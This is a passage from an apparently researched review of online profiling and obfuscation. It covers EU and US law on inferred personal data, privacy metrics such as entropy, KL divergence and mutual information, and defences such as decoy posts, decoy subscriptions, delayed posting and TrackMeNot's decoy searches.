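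Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same pattern in 7,051 notes from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with 95% saved unprompted. They also describe notes that turned a passing complaint, such as a cough, into what looks like a lasting trait. Both studies cover an older version of the feature. OpenAI has since introduced a newer version it calls "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations in the background and may therefore infer more.

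### What European law says about inferred data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferred attributes as well as stated ones. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody, for example to predict their health, interests or economic situation. Estimating a user's income from the birthday they typed in is profiling in this sense, but storing the birthday is not.

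The GDPR allows profiling if the company has a legal ground for it, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. People can ask for a copy of the data about them and have errors corrected. If a company profiles them for direct marketing, they can make it stop simply by objecting. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Choosing which ad to show would rarely count as such a decision.

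The GDPR sets much stricter rules for what it calls special categories of data, which include data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies. The two most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

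The Court of Justice of the EU has said in several cases that this ban can cover attributes that nobody stated, which is crucial for profilers. The first case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of partners. In 2022 the court ruled that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that publishing it therefore counts as processing special category data.

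The court applied the same reasoning to Meta in 2023, in C-252/21. The German competition authority had objected to the way Meta linked Facebook accounts to its users' activity on other websites and apps. The court held that this can involve special category data if the visits reveal, say, a political opinion, even if the information is wrong or Meta wasn't looking for it.

The court also read the exception for public data narrowly. Visiting a website doesn't make a user's data public, and clicking a "like" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the like to everyone. The judgment made it very difficult for Meta to justify personalised advertising without consent.

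The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought the third case, C-446/21, after receiving ads aimed at gay people although his Facebook profile did not mention his sexual orientation. He had spoken about it at a public event, but in 2024 the court ruled that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, collected outside Facebook, to personalise ads. It also ruled that the principle of data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type. Caravaca and colleagues argue that platforms breach this principle when they assign hundreds of irrelevant interests to users.

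These rulings do not settle how reliable an inference must be before the ban applies. A partner's name is nearly conclusive evidence of sexual orientation, whereas a like for Britney Spears is a weak signal, though it was among those that helped Kosinski and colleagues predict orientation. If every weak signal counted, almost any record of somebody's tastes would be special category data, and ordinary services would need explicit consent for nearly everything. But a company could avoid a ban limited to near-certain signals by combining many weak ones. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, C-21/23, the court treated orders for medicines as health data even though the customer might have bought them for someone else. The inference therefore does not have to be certain, but the court has not set a minimum probability.

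A second EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even with the user's consent. Platforms also may not show ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, but they do not have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their feed that does not rely on profiling.

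These rules apply to services such as social networks and marketplaces, but not to the ads on an ordinary news site. They restrict only how a platform uses a profile to choose ads. The GDPR governs whether the platform may build the profile.

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. The GDPR might then no longer cover some pseudonymous profiles. A leaked earlier draft would also have limited the special categories to data that reveal a sensitive attribute directly. That would have undone much of the case law on inference, but the Commission dropped it before publishing the proposal. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers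 to reject the new definition of personal data. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text before it can become law.

### How US law differs

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. Federal rules cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records held by doctors and insurers, or particular groups, such as children under 13. Otherwise, the authorities mostly rely on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that profiles adults and accurately describes the profiling in its privacy policy often breaks no federal law.

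According to the California Attorney General, US states accused Meta of illegally collecting data from under-13s, making design choices that put young users at risk, and lying about safety. They relied on the federal children's privacy law and on state advertising and competition laws. The settlement requires Meta to infer every user's age, whereas the Digital Services Act specifically avoids making platforms collect more data for that purpose. EFF notes that the settlement adds no privacy protection for users whom Meta classes as adults.

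Some states go further. California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the company drew them from public sources. But California's law generally lets companies profile people until they object, while the GDPR requires a legal ground from the start. California's law also covers only businesses above a certain size and those that earn most of their income from selling or sharing personal data.

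### Profilers whom the rules do not reach

All of these laws were written mainly with organisations in mind. The GDPR exempts what a person does in "a purely personal or household activity". This exemption probably covers somebody who pastes a neighbour's posts into a chatbot out of curiosity and asks for the neighbour's religion and income. It would not cover an employer or landlord who did the same. It also would not cover anyone who posted the result on a public website, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that publishing to the whole internet is not a household activity.

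The company that runs the chatbot is still subject to the GDPR, but no company is involved when somebody runs a downloaded model at home. The Digital Services Act does not cover that person either, since it applies to online services and not to the people who read them. The EU's AI Act bans some systems that infer sensitive attributes from biometric data, such as faces, but the ban does not extend to inferences from posts or likes.

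US law gives even less protection against profiling by individuals, because people are largely free to collect and analyse public information. Laws against stalking, harassment or fraud apply to what somebody does with a profile, so the victim can usually act only after the harm has begun.

The law is also hard to enforce where it does apply. The maker of a browser extension who secretly profiled European users from the ads they were shown would almost certainly breach the GDPR. But the users would not know to complain, or which company to ask for the data they have a right to see, and the maker could be on another continent.

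## How privacy protection is measured

The law does not reach many profilers, so users may try to mislead them with obfuscation instead. Researchers can judge such a defence only if they state how they measure privacy and what the attacker knows. Wagner and Eckhoff (2018), in *Technical Privacy Metrics*, describe more than 80 measures. They warn that testing a defence against a weak attacker overstates the protection, and that results for two defences are comparable only if both were tested against the same attacker. They also observe that papers on attacks tend to report how often the attacker succeeds, whereas papers on defences tend to use measures that make the defence look good.

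### The entropy of an interest profile

Researchers often treat an interest profile as a probability distribution, in which each category's share is the probability that a randomly chosen post belongs to it. Suppose a user has written three posts about sport, one about cooking and none about science or health. The profile is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0). Shannon entropy measures how evenly the posts are spread:

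H(*p*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of category *i*, and empty categories add nothing. Here the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. The maximum for four categories is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which requires 25% of the posts in each.

To reach this maximum with decoys, the user has to bring every category up to three posts, the number already about sport. That takes two decoys about cooking, three about science and three about health, or 8 decoys for 4 real posts. But just one decoy about science and one about health raise the entropy to 1.79 bits, and the other six add only 0.21.

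In *Measuring the privacy of user profiles in personalized information systems*, Parra-Arnau, Rebollo-Monedero and Forné (2013) interpret entropy as a measure of anonymity. Following an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they count the ways in which a profile can arise. For example, four posts about sport have only one possible order of topics. Three posts about sport and one about cooking have four, and four posts on four different topics have 24. If every sequence of topics is equally likely, high-entropy profiles are more common, so their owners attract less attention from an attacker looking for unusual people.

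People do not choose topics at random, so a perfectly even profile may be rare. Parra-Arnau and colleagues accept that a user who knew how common each profile really is should use that information instead.

### Looking like nobody in particular or like everybody

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution *p* is from a reference distribution *q*:

D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

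The divergence is 0 when the two profiles are identical. If *q* is the uniform profile, with equal shares in all *n* categories, the divergence equals log₂ *n* − H(*p*). The example profile is therefore 2 − 0.81, or about 1.19 bits, from uniform. Raising its entropy is the same as reducing this divergence.

The reference can also be the population's average profile, *q*, which Parra-Arnau and colleagues recommend when the user knows it. If people drew their posts at random from *q*, the probability that *k* posts would produce the profile *p* would be roughly 2 to the power −*k*D(*p*‖*q*). Profiles close to the average would then be common, so their owners would be hard to single out.

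Making a user's profile uniform hides their particular interests, but this can conflict with the goal of making them blend in with the population. Suppose the population's posts are 60% about sport, 20% about cooking, 10% about science and 10% about health. The example user's profile is only 0.32 bits from this average. Flattening it would make the user stand out more, by increasing the distance to 0.43 bits.

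The two goals also require different decoys. The table compares two users: one with the same interests as before but ten times as many posts, and one who writes mainly about health.

| Real posts | Decoys for a uniform profile | Decoys for the average profile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sport, 10 cooking | 80 (20 cooking, 30 science, 30 health) | 10 (5 science, 5 health) |
| 10 science, 30 health | 80 (30 sport, 30 cooking, 20 science) | 260 (180 sport, 60 cooking, 20 science) |

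In general, the smallest possible total is the number of real posts multiplied by the largest ratio *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*. This ratio is 0.75/0.6, or 1.25, for the sports fan imitating the average, and 0.75/0.1, or 7.5, for the person who writes about health. Imitating the average takes the fewest extra posts for people who are already typical and the most for those with unusual interests, who probably need protection more.

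Balsa's thesis on decoys, *Chaff-based profile obfuscation* (2019), points out that the average may not describe a real person. If half the population wrote only about sport and the other half only about cooking, a user who wrote equally about both would stand out.

Parra-Arnau and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to know whether the user belongs to a particular group, such as people with a certain illness. This attacker compares the user's profile with the typical profile *g* of the group and the typical profile *g*′ of everyone else, and assigns the user to the group if

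D(*p*‖*g*) ≤ D(*p*‖*g*′) + γ,

where a higher γ makes the attacker readier to do so. The user now benefits from a large divergence from *g*, whereas someone hiding in the crowd wants a small divergence from the average. In a town where nearly everyone follows football, looking average would not help a fan who wants to conceal being one.

### When the attacker can filter out the decoys

Parra-Arnau and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know, or ignores, that the user has altered the profile. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it. If the decoys have recognisable wording or appear at regular intervals, the attacker can delete them. This would return the flattened profile, with three posts in each category, to its original counts of 3, 1, 0 and 0, even though its measured entropy was the maximum 2 bits.

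The attacker may not need to recognise individual decoys. Suppose the user adds only the two decoys about science and health, which gives counts of 3, 1, 1 and 1. A program that always fills the emptiest categories first would not have added a sport post, so all three sport posts must be real. An attacker who knows that two of the six posts are decoys can work out that sport makes up three quarters of the user's real posts.

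Complete flattening hides which category is the user's favourite, but can still reveal how unevenly the real posts were spread across categories. If the attacker knows that 8 of the 12 posts are decoys and that the program adds as few decoys as possible, they can work out that the user wrote three posts in one category and one in another.

Balsa found this kind of weakness in a published defence for search engine users, whose designers measured privacy by how far the altered profile diverged from the population average. Even when the two matched exactly, an attacker able to estimate the share of decoys could rule out many possible real profiles. Balsa also notes that a user with exactly average interests would get a perfect score without any defence, even though the search engine would know those interests precisely.

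### Counting the attacker's correct guesses

A more direct test is to run an attack on the altered data and compare its accuracy with that of guessing from base rates. Jia and Gong (2018) did this in *AttriGuard* for 25 cities, using app ratings from Gong and Liu's data. Without a defence, the best classifiers were 43–44% accurate at naming a city where the user had lived, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. A defence that reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 22% would halve it but still leave about a third of their advantage over guessing.

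No defence can push a sensible attacker's accuracy below 10% in this test, because the attacker can ignore the user's data and always guess the most common city. Very low accuracy can even indicate poor protection. If an attribute has two values and a classifier is right only 20% of the time, an attacker who discovers this can reverse its answers and be right 80% of the time.

For ages and places, the size of the error matters too. An attacker who guesses 41 for someone aged 42 is wrong but still knows the person's age almost exactly. Researchers therefore also calculate the average distance between the guess and the truth.

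Others measure the attacker's uncertainty by applying entropy to the attacker's beliefs instead of the user's interests. Wagner and Eckhoff give an example of how this can mislead. One attacker has narrowed a search to 20 equally likely people. Another has 101 candidates, but gives one of them a probability of 50% and the other hundred 0.5% each. The entropy is about 4.3 bits in both cases, yet the first attacker's best guess has a 5% chance of being right and the second's has a 50% chance. Entropy also does not show whether the attacker is right, since an attacker can be certain and wrong.

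The main weakness of measuring protection by the accuracy of attacks is that the result applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. Balsa explains that an attack may fail because the defence is strong, or because the attacker used a poor method or had the wrong background information.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the altered data reveals about an attribute, whichever classifier the attacker uses. If *S* is the attribute and *U* is the data after the defence has changed it,

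I(*S*; *U*) = H(*S*) − H(*S*|*U*),

where H(*S*) is the uncertainty of someone who knows only the base rates, and H(*S*|*U*) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Suppose an attribute has two equally common values, so that the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If the data always leaves the attacker 80% sure of the right value, 0.72 bits remain and the data has revealed 0.28. If a defence reduces this confidence to 60%, the data reveals only 0.03 bits. When mutual information is 0, the data is independent of the attribute, and no attacker can use it to beat the base rate.

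du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, use mutual information to design defences. They assume a strong attacker who knows how the data relates to the attribute and exactly how the defence alters the data at random. Their method looks for the way of altering the data that minimises I(*S*; *U*) while keeping the average distortion below a limit that the user can accept.

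Standard software can solve this problem when there are few possible records. But the solution must include a probability of turning each possible record into every other. If a profile records whether a user liked each of 20 films, there are about a million possible records and a trillion probabilities. Jia and Gong therefore regard exact solutions as impractical for real profiles. The designer also needs to know the true relationship between the data and the attribute, but can usually only estimate it.

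Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a few people are seriously harmed. If a defence fully revealed a two-valued attribute for one user in 100 and nothing about the others, the average leakage would be 0.01 bits. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz therefore also define a maximum leakage, which is based on the single most revealing output and would be 1 bit in this example.

### Why local differential privacy protects the record

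Differential privacy limits how much a change in the original data can affect what others see. In the local version, software on the user's device randomises the data before sending it. It satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible records *r* and *r*′ and any output *u*,

P(*u*|*r*) ≤ e^ε × P(*u*|*r*′).

When ε is small, the output is weak evidence about which record produced it. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows.

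Jia and Gong point out that local differential privacy has a different goal from preventing attribute inference. It makes any two records hard to tell apart, including records that differ only in ways unrelated to the attribute. A user who wants to hide their city might not mind revealing that they like chess, but the noise has to hide that too.

Applying the guarantee to each entry separately needs less noise, but can still let an attacker infer the attribute. Suppose a device reports each of 100 possible likes correctly with probability 75% and reverses it otherwise. Each report is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, for each like. Suppose also that men like each of these pages with probability 60% and women with probability 40%, independently of the other pages. After randomisation, the reported rates are 55% and 45%. An attacker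 can't be sure about any single like, but can infer gender with about 84% accuracy by counting the reported likes, compared with 98% without the noise.

Protecting the whole record with an ε of 1.1 would hide gender as well. But if the device spread the noise evenly, each report would be correct only about 50.3% of the time, and the likes would be almost useless for recommendations.

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz proved a related result for the original form of differential privacy, in which the owner of a database adds noise to its published totals. The noise is meant to hide any one entry. In their counterexample, the entries are so closely correlated that the true total is always a multiple of some number *k*. An attacker who rounds the published total to the nearest multiple is right with a probability of about 1 − e^(−*k*ε/2). If *k* is 100 and ε is 0.1, a strict setting, that is 99.3%. A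 person's likes are correlated too, though less strongly, and profilers rely on such patterns.

### What a defence costs

A user could defeat most profilers by deleting everything, so a measure of privacy means little without a measure of utility. The relevant drawbacks depend on the defence.

| Cost | Typical cause | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost relevance | Altered ratings or search queries | Fall in the accuracy of recommendations, share of useful results lost |
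| Altered meaning | Rewritten posts, deleted tags | Readers' judgement of whether the meaning has survived, share of tags lost |
| Extra traffic | Decoy queries | Decoys as a share of all queries |
| Annoyance to readers | Decoy posts | Number of decoys that followers see, followers lost |

Researchers often use a simpler substitute for the actual harm a defence does to the user. Jia and Gong, for example, count how many of a user's ratings the defence changes, because including recommendation quality would make their calculations intractable. The count is easy to understand, but one false rating for a favourite film could do more damage than several for films the user barely remembers.

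Protecting one user's privacy can make a service worse for other people. Parra-Arnau (2012), in *Privacy Protection of User Profiles in Personalized Information Systems*, studied users who withheld some of the tags they would normally attach to web pages. Those tags help parental control filters decide which pages to block, so the study measured how often a filter wrongly blocked or allowed a page after users withheld tags. It found no significant loss of accuracy.

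## Adding decoy posts and subscriptions

### Filling the gaps in an interest profile

Users can distort their interest profiles without deleting anything by publishing decoy posts about subjects they rarely mention. A program can identify those subjects with the same method that Viejo uses to turn posts into interest profiles. In 2012, Viejo and two colleagues built a defence for Twitter based on this idea.

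Their program first profiles the user as an outsider would, then publishes fake messages in categories that make up a small share of the profile. These messages use terms close in meaning to those in the real posts, so they should look less out of place than random text. After a post about a cup final, for instance, a decoy about knee injuries would add to the Health category while still relating to football. The program leaves the real posts unchanged, so followers can still read them.

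The researchers tested the program on posts from well-known Twitter users. According to their abstract, it effectively obfuscated the profiles, but the abstract includes no figures for how even the profiles became, how many decoys this took or how well random decoys would have worked.

How well decoys hide a user's interests depends on their subjects. The user in the previous section who had written 30 posts about sport and 10 about cooking needed 80 decoys for a uniform profile over four categories. If the same 80 decoys were on random subjects, about 20 would land in each category, giving counts of 50, 30, 20 and 20. Sport would still be the clear favourite, even though the entropy would be 1.89 bits out of a possible 2. A profiler who knew about the random decoys could also subtract 20 from each count and recover the real profile almost exactly.

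### Decoy subscriptions

The accounts a user follows can reveal as much as their posts. Someone who follows several accounts about one illness may well have it. In 2013, Papadopoulos, Papadogiannakis and colleagues proposed *k-subscription*, a way to hide such interests from the service itself. When a user follows a sensitive account, a browser extension also follows *k* − 1 decoy accounts from a shared list, on subjects such as health, religion and politics. It then removes the decoys' posts from the user's feed.

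If *k* is 50, the service might give each account a 1 in 50 chance of being the real interest. But it can guess more accurately by estimating how many people are truly interested in each account. Suppose a million people use the extension, 10,000 of them (1%) are interested in a certain account, and the list contains 1,000 accounts.

- If the extension picks decoys with equal probability, each of the other 990,000 people has about a 5% chance of following this account as a decoy. That adds about 47,000 followers, so about 17% of all its followers are really interested.
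- If the extension favours popular accounts, so that each pick has a 1% chance of landing on this one, about 39% of the others follow it. That adds about 385,000 followers, and only 2.5% of the total are really interested.

The second method is the one the extension uses, and Papadopoulos and colleagues give its result in this case as 0.02. In general, if a share *p* of users are interested in an account and an uninterested user follows it as a decoy with probability *n*, the service's confidence is

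*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*n*).

This is the earlier formula for precision, with a recall of 1 because everyone who is interested follows the account. The confidence can't fall below the base rate, *p*, however many decoys users add.

The formula also shows that a user is protected mostly by strangers who happen to pick the same account as a decoy, while the user's own decoys help to hide other people's interests. This works less well for somebody with several related interests, because few strangers will pick the whole set. With equally likely decoys, as in the first case above, the formula gives a confidence of about 52% for a user who follows three related accounts with 49 decoys each. With 199 decoys each, the confidence drops below 2%, but the user then follows 600 of the 1,000 accounts.

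A simulation with a million users confirmed the problem. To make it realistic, the researchers collected the followers of 500 Twitter accounts about disability and found that about 92% followed only one of them. The average confidence fell quickly as *k* increased. But for values of *k* up to 30, at least one user always had a combination of interests that nobody else had picked, so the service could identify that user's interests with certainty.

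The extension took little time to run. Following 100 accounts took just over a minute, and opening Twitter with 100 accounts per real interest took 7.7 seconds instead of 2.8. Twitter's link shortener can record which links a user opens, so the extension hid the user's real clicks by opening every short link from every account the user followed, then showing only the page the user wanted.

However, Papadopoulos and colleagues assume that the service only watches and never sets traps, such as fake accounts. They also assume that users never post, reply or share anything about the sensitive subject. A single reply to a fellow patient, for example, could reveal a user's real interest.

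Because the extension adds decoys only when someone follows an account on the shared list, the service can infer from a burst of decoys that the user has some sensitive interest. The decoys may also suggest illnesses or beliefs that the user does not have. The extension hides them from the user's own screen, but on most Twitter accounts anyone can see them in the list of accounts the user follows.

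### Hiding one attribute and showing the rest

Many people want to hide one fact about themselves but are happy to reveal others. For example, an activist may want followers to know their politics but not where they live. *Multifaceted Privacy* (Zakhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduces Aegis, a program that suggests what else such users could post.

Aegis assumes a profiler that looks up who uses each hashtag. If 60% of the people who post a hashtag live in New York, the hashtag gets a score of 60% for New York. The profiler averages these scores over all the user's hashtags and picks the state with the highest average. Aegis makes the same calculation before it publishes a post. If one state stands out too clearly, it suggests hashtags that are popular with people who share the user's public attributes but live elsewhere. So it would not suggest #BuildTheWall to an opponent of the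 border wall, even if that hashtag were popular in another state.

Aegis lets the user choose how many values to hide among. Hiding a home state among three requires the averages for the first- and third-ranked states to be within ten percentage points of each other. The same limit applies to the gap between "male" and "female". In one example, a man who supports the Golden State Warriors basketball team posts #gowarriors, which puts "male" 43 points ahead. Aegis suggests #womenintech, which cuts the lead to 19 points, then #organicfood (11 points) and #bodybuilding (7 points). It then stops because the lead is within the ten-point limit.

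Zakhary and colleagues tested the program on simulated profiles, using hashtags from a 1% sample of 2017 tweets. Hiding a user's state among three possible states took an average of one decoy when the original hashtag was weakly linked to a state, and four when it was strongly linked. The decoys barely changed what the profiler inferred about gender and ethnicity, which the simulated users wanted to keep public.

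The stopping rule has a serious weakness, though. After the three decoys in the example, "male" still leads by 7 points, so a profiler who ignores the size of the lead and always picks the leading value would make the same guess as before. If Aegis always stops before another value takes the lead, this simple adaptive attack defeats the protection completely. A better rule would sometimes, at random, let a false value take the lead, so that the leading value no longer revealed the truth.

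Aegis is also meant only for new accounts, because a profiler could already have inferred the attribute from older posts. It does not protect against inference from the user's friends, whose home cities may reveal the user's own.

### Delaying posts to hide a daily rhythm

Users can hide the times of day they usually post without adding fake posts. *Smart Deferral of Messages for Privacy Protection in Online Social Networks* (Parra-Arnau, Gómez Mármol and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that holds back some posts from a user's busy hours and releases them in quiet ones. If it delays enough posts, every hour of the day has the same share of the user's posts.

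The share of posts that the program must delay is the sum of each busy hour's excess over an even share of 1/24. If a user sleeps for eight hours and posts evenly during the other 16, each waking hour has 6.25% of the posts, about 2.1 percentage points more than an even share. Over 16 hours, the excess adds up to a third of all posts.

The results for real users were similar. Of 144 Twitter users with an average of 1,879 tweets each, 74% would have had to delay roughly 20–40% of their posts to get a flat posting rhythm. Across all 144 users, the share of posts to delay ranged from 12% to 67%.

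The mean delay was 3.89 hours, but this figure counts posts that went out immediately as zero. In the example above, a delayed post waits 12 hours on average, and the mean over all posts is four hours. The real users' delayed posts therefore probably waited about half a day too. That hardly matters for a holiday photo, but it would make a message confirming a meeting that evening useless. The program could give urgent posts priority, but this would make the posting rhythm less even.

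Flattening raised the median user's entropy by only about 11%, but entropy is a poor measure of the benefit here. Without any delays, the example user already has 4 of a possible 4.58 bits, even though their activity clearly shows when they sleep.

Parra-Arnau and colleagues again assume that the profiler does not account for the defence. A flat rhythm would be conspicuous, since few people post as much at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Imitating the population's average rhythm would attract less attention. The program also relies on the user's habits staying the same after it has learned them, which its designers admit is unrealistic. If a user's activity shifted during Ramadan, as in the earlier example, the program would keep applying delays calculated for ordinary months, and some of the shift would probably be visible.

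### What followers and platforms see

Unlike delayed posts, decoy posts are fake. Parra-Arnau and colleagues rejected them for social networks because they thought users would be reluctant to write them, and because fake posts interfere with the exchange of information that the networks are for. In 2014, Viejo raised a related concern about decoy searches, calling for research into whether real users would be willing to use such tools.

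Decoy posts are more likely than decoy subscriptions to bother a user's followers, because followers have to read them. With four decoys for every strongly revealing post, followers would see five posts instead of one. The test of Aegis could not measure how they would react, because it used simulated profiles, which have no followers.

Zakhary and colleagues were inspired by "chaffing and winnowing", a method devised by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest in which the sender and the recipient share a secret that lets the recipient discard fake messages. On a public account, friends cannot filter out the decoys this way, because some of the followers may be profilers, who would also see any label marking a post as a decoy. A user could privately warn a few close friends, but they would still have to scroll past the decoys.

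Decoy posts annoy followers less when they suit the user's public image. For example, followers of a cookery writer might enjoy a decoy about growing tomatoes. But this limits which attributes the user can hide, because a decoy that fits everything followers know about the user cannot contradict much of it.

Platforms could also mistake decoys for spam. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to read a user's profile and tweets. Taken together, the tweets can reveal repeated topics, the timing of links and automated activity. A program that publishes decoys on a schedule could easily produce such patterns, and following 100 accounts in about a minute also looks automated. X suspended many of the fake accounts in Alizadeh and colleagues' test, but no real people were behind those accounts. It is unclear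 how often a platform would suspend a genuine user for posting decoys.

Aegis, developed by Zakhary and colleagues, tries to avoid signs of automation by requiring users to write each decoy in their own style. The program then publishes real and fake posts in random order at random intervals. This should make the decoys harder to recognise, but it also creates much more work for users. The researchers suggest that a language model could learn the user's style and write the decoys instead, which would save time but might make them look automated again.

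Decoy posts also raise a question of honesty. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) addresses a different problem, which is that deleting a post can draw attention to it. Its defence hides the deletions that matter among decoy deletions. In an appendix, the paper rejects machine-written fakes, partly because publishing them from real accounts "raises serious ethical concerns". Using bot accounts would not help much, because an attacker who recognised a bot would recognise all its decoys at once. The defence therefore uses posts that real people have volunteered.

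A decoy post can work without saying anything false about the user. "Good article on kidney transplants" makes no claim about the user and may even be true, whereas "I start dialysis on Monday" is false, could frighten the user's family and might reach an insurer. A profiler that counts topics would put both posts under Health, so the first works just as well against it.

### When one post gives the answer

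Decoy posts on unrelated topics protect less against a language model than against a profiler that only counts topics. Suppose a user writes one post about their own dialysis and ten decoys about football. Health makes up only 9% of the interest profile, so a topic counter would label the user a football fan. But people with kidney disease write about football about as often as other people do, so the decoys would not lower a language model's estimate that the user has the disease.

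Recent evidence suggests that inferences often depend on a few posts. *GraphProfiler* (2026) presents a language-model profiler that links each prediction to the posts behind it. The profiler had a success rate of 86.7% on the eight attributes in SynthPAI, the benchmark of invented people, and cited evidence for over 98% of its predictions. Removing the cited posts reduced its success substantially more than removing the same number of random posts. The experiment did not test decoys, but it suggests that adding many irrelevant posts would protect a user less than deleting or rewriting a post that the inference depends on.

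A decoy can weaken a clear statement only if it provides evidence for a different conclusion. For example, a user who has mentioned a tram stop in Melbourne could write about another one in Zurich. Aegis works roughly like this, although its decoys only offset other hashtags and might not outweigh a detailed anecdote. The decoys most likely to mislead a profiler that interprets the text of posts are therefore false statements about the user's own life. Harmless posts on other subjects are easy to write but do little against such a profiler.

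Even those may fail if the profiler can check them against other sources, as the agent built by Paleka and colleagues did. A false home city is easier to maintain on a pseudonymous account, because the profiler has nothing else to compare it with.

### Can language models recognise decoys?

There seems to be no published test of whether current language models can tell decoy posts from a user's real ones. Older research gives reasons to expect that they could. According to Viejo, computer-generated decoy searches can be recognised by their meaning or grammar, and a search engine can learn their schedule if it is predictable. Both weaknesses apply to posts, which are usually longer than searches and so contain more clues. A model could also detect that the user never returns to a decoy's subject or answers replies about it. If the decoy program is public, an attacker can run it to produce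 example decoys.

Language models can write far more convincing decoys than the programs of 2012 could. A fair test would need users' real posts, decoys in the same style and a profiling model that has been told which defence is in use. It should also measure whether the decoys make the model's inferences less accurate, because the model might fail to identify the decoys and still infer the attribute the user wants to hide from one real post.

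The nearest recent experiment, in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), concerns web traffic. It tests how well an eavesdropper can infer a user's request and traits from the sites an AI agent visits while searching the web for that user. As a defence, a language model writes decoy requests, optionally for a made-up person whose religion or politics differ from the user's, and the agent carries them out alongside the real one. A single decoy lowered two scores for how well the eavesdropper recovered the real request, one by 0.10 and the other by 0.23. But this eavesdropper sees only a mixture of website addresses, whereas someone profiling a social media account can read every decoy in full.

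## Adding and rewriting search queries

### What searches reveal

People type things into a search engine that they would never post. In 2006, to help researchers, the internet company AOL published about 21 million searches that some 650,000 customers had made over three months. AOL had replaced the customers' names with numbers, but two New York Times reporters traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia (Erola Cañellas, 2013, *Contributions to Privacy in Web Search Engines*).

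Arnold's searches included "60 single men", "dog that urinates on everything", landscapers in Lilburn and several people with the surname Arnold. Together they revealed a town, a family name and a rough age, though no single search identified her. AOL apologised and withdrew the data, but copies survived, and researchers have since used them to test many defences against search profiling.

Even one search can reveal both a place and a problem, as in Erola Cañellas's example, "Drug Clinic Portland". A series of searches usually reveals more. In *Incognito*, Masood, Vatsalan and colleagues (2018) describe an AOL user who asked about pregnancy with antiphospholipid disorder (which causes blood clots), the cost of the drug heparin during pregnancy, and whether giving up smoking could cause a miscarriage. They concluded that the user was pregnant, although some of the searches would also fit someone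 hoping to conceive.

Users can try to hide who is searching. Tor, for example, relays traffic through several computers so that the search engine cannot tell where it came from. But searches through Tor took about ten seconds on average in one test that Erola Cañellas cites, and anonymous users get no personalised results. Arnold's case also shows that the searches themselves can identify someone. Users can instead change what the search engine learns from their searches by adding decoy searches or rewriting their own.

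### TrackMeNot's random decoys

TrackMeNot is a Firefox extension that sends decoy searches in the background. *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2010) describes how it generates them, based on a reading of its code. The extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches, and picks one at random for each search. Sometimes it shortens the phrase to its longest word or puts it in quotation marks. It then replaces a random entry in the list with a new term from the results page.

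TrackMeNot also takes terms from the results of the user's real searches, so the decoys should gradually move closer to the user's interests. To imitate a person's searching, it can send several related searches in a burst and click on results that aren't advertisements. Still, many decoys read like scraps of headlines, such as "meet genius sochi opening" and "thai election rejected", which Viejo found in its log. A decoy about bombs or drugs can also cause trouble for the user.

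To test the extension, Peddinti and Saxena chose 60 people from the AOL data and replayed a month of each person's searches in a browser running TrackMeNot. They acted as a search engine that had stored the same person's searches from the previous two months. They also ran a separate copy of TrackMeNot for a week to collect 42,334 decoys, and trained standard classifiers to tell real searches from decoys.

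On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. They found every real search for some users, but fewer than one in ten for others.

Peddinti and Saxena conclude that almost any search their classifiers flagged as real was real, but that depends on the share of all searches that are real. Suppose TrackMeNot sends one decoy a minute, or about 43,000 a month, to hide 30 real searches. At the classifiers' average error rates, the search engine would flag about 15 real searches and 9 decoys as real, so more than a third of the flagged searches would be fake. With 300 real searches, it would flag about 147 real ones and the same 9 decoys. TrackMeNot may therefore give people who rarely search more protection than the averages suggest. Most AOL users made fewer than 100 searches in three months.

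The attack also required the user's own search history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on another person's searches, the classifiers found none of the user's real ones. But a search engine normally has that history, unless the user installed TrackMeNot before making any searches.

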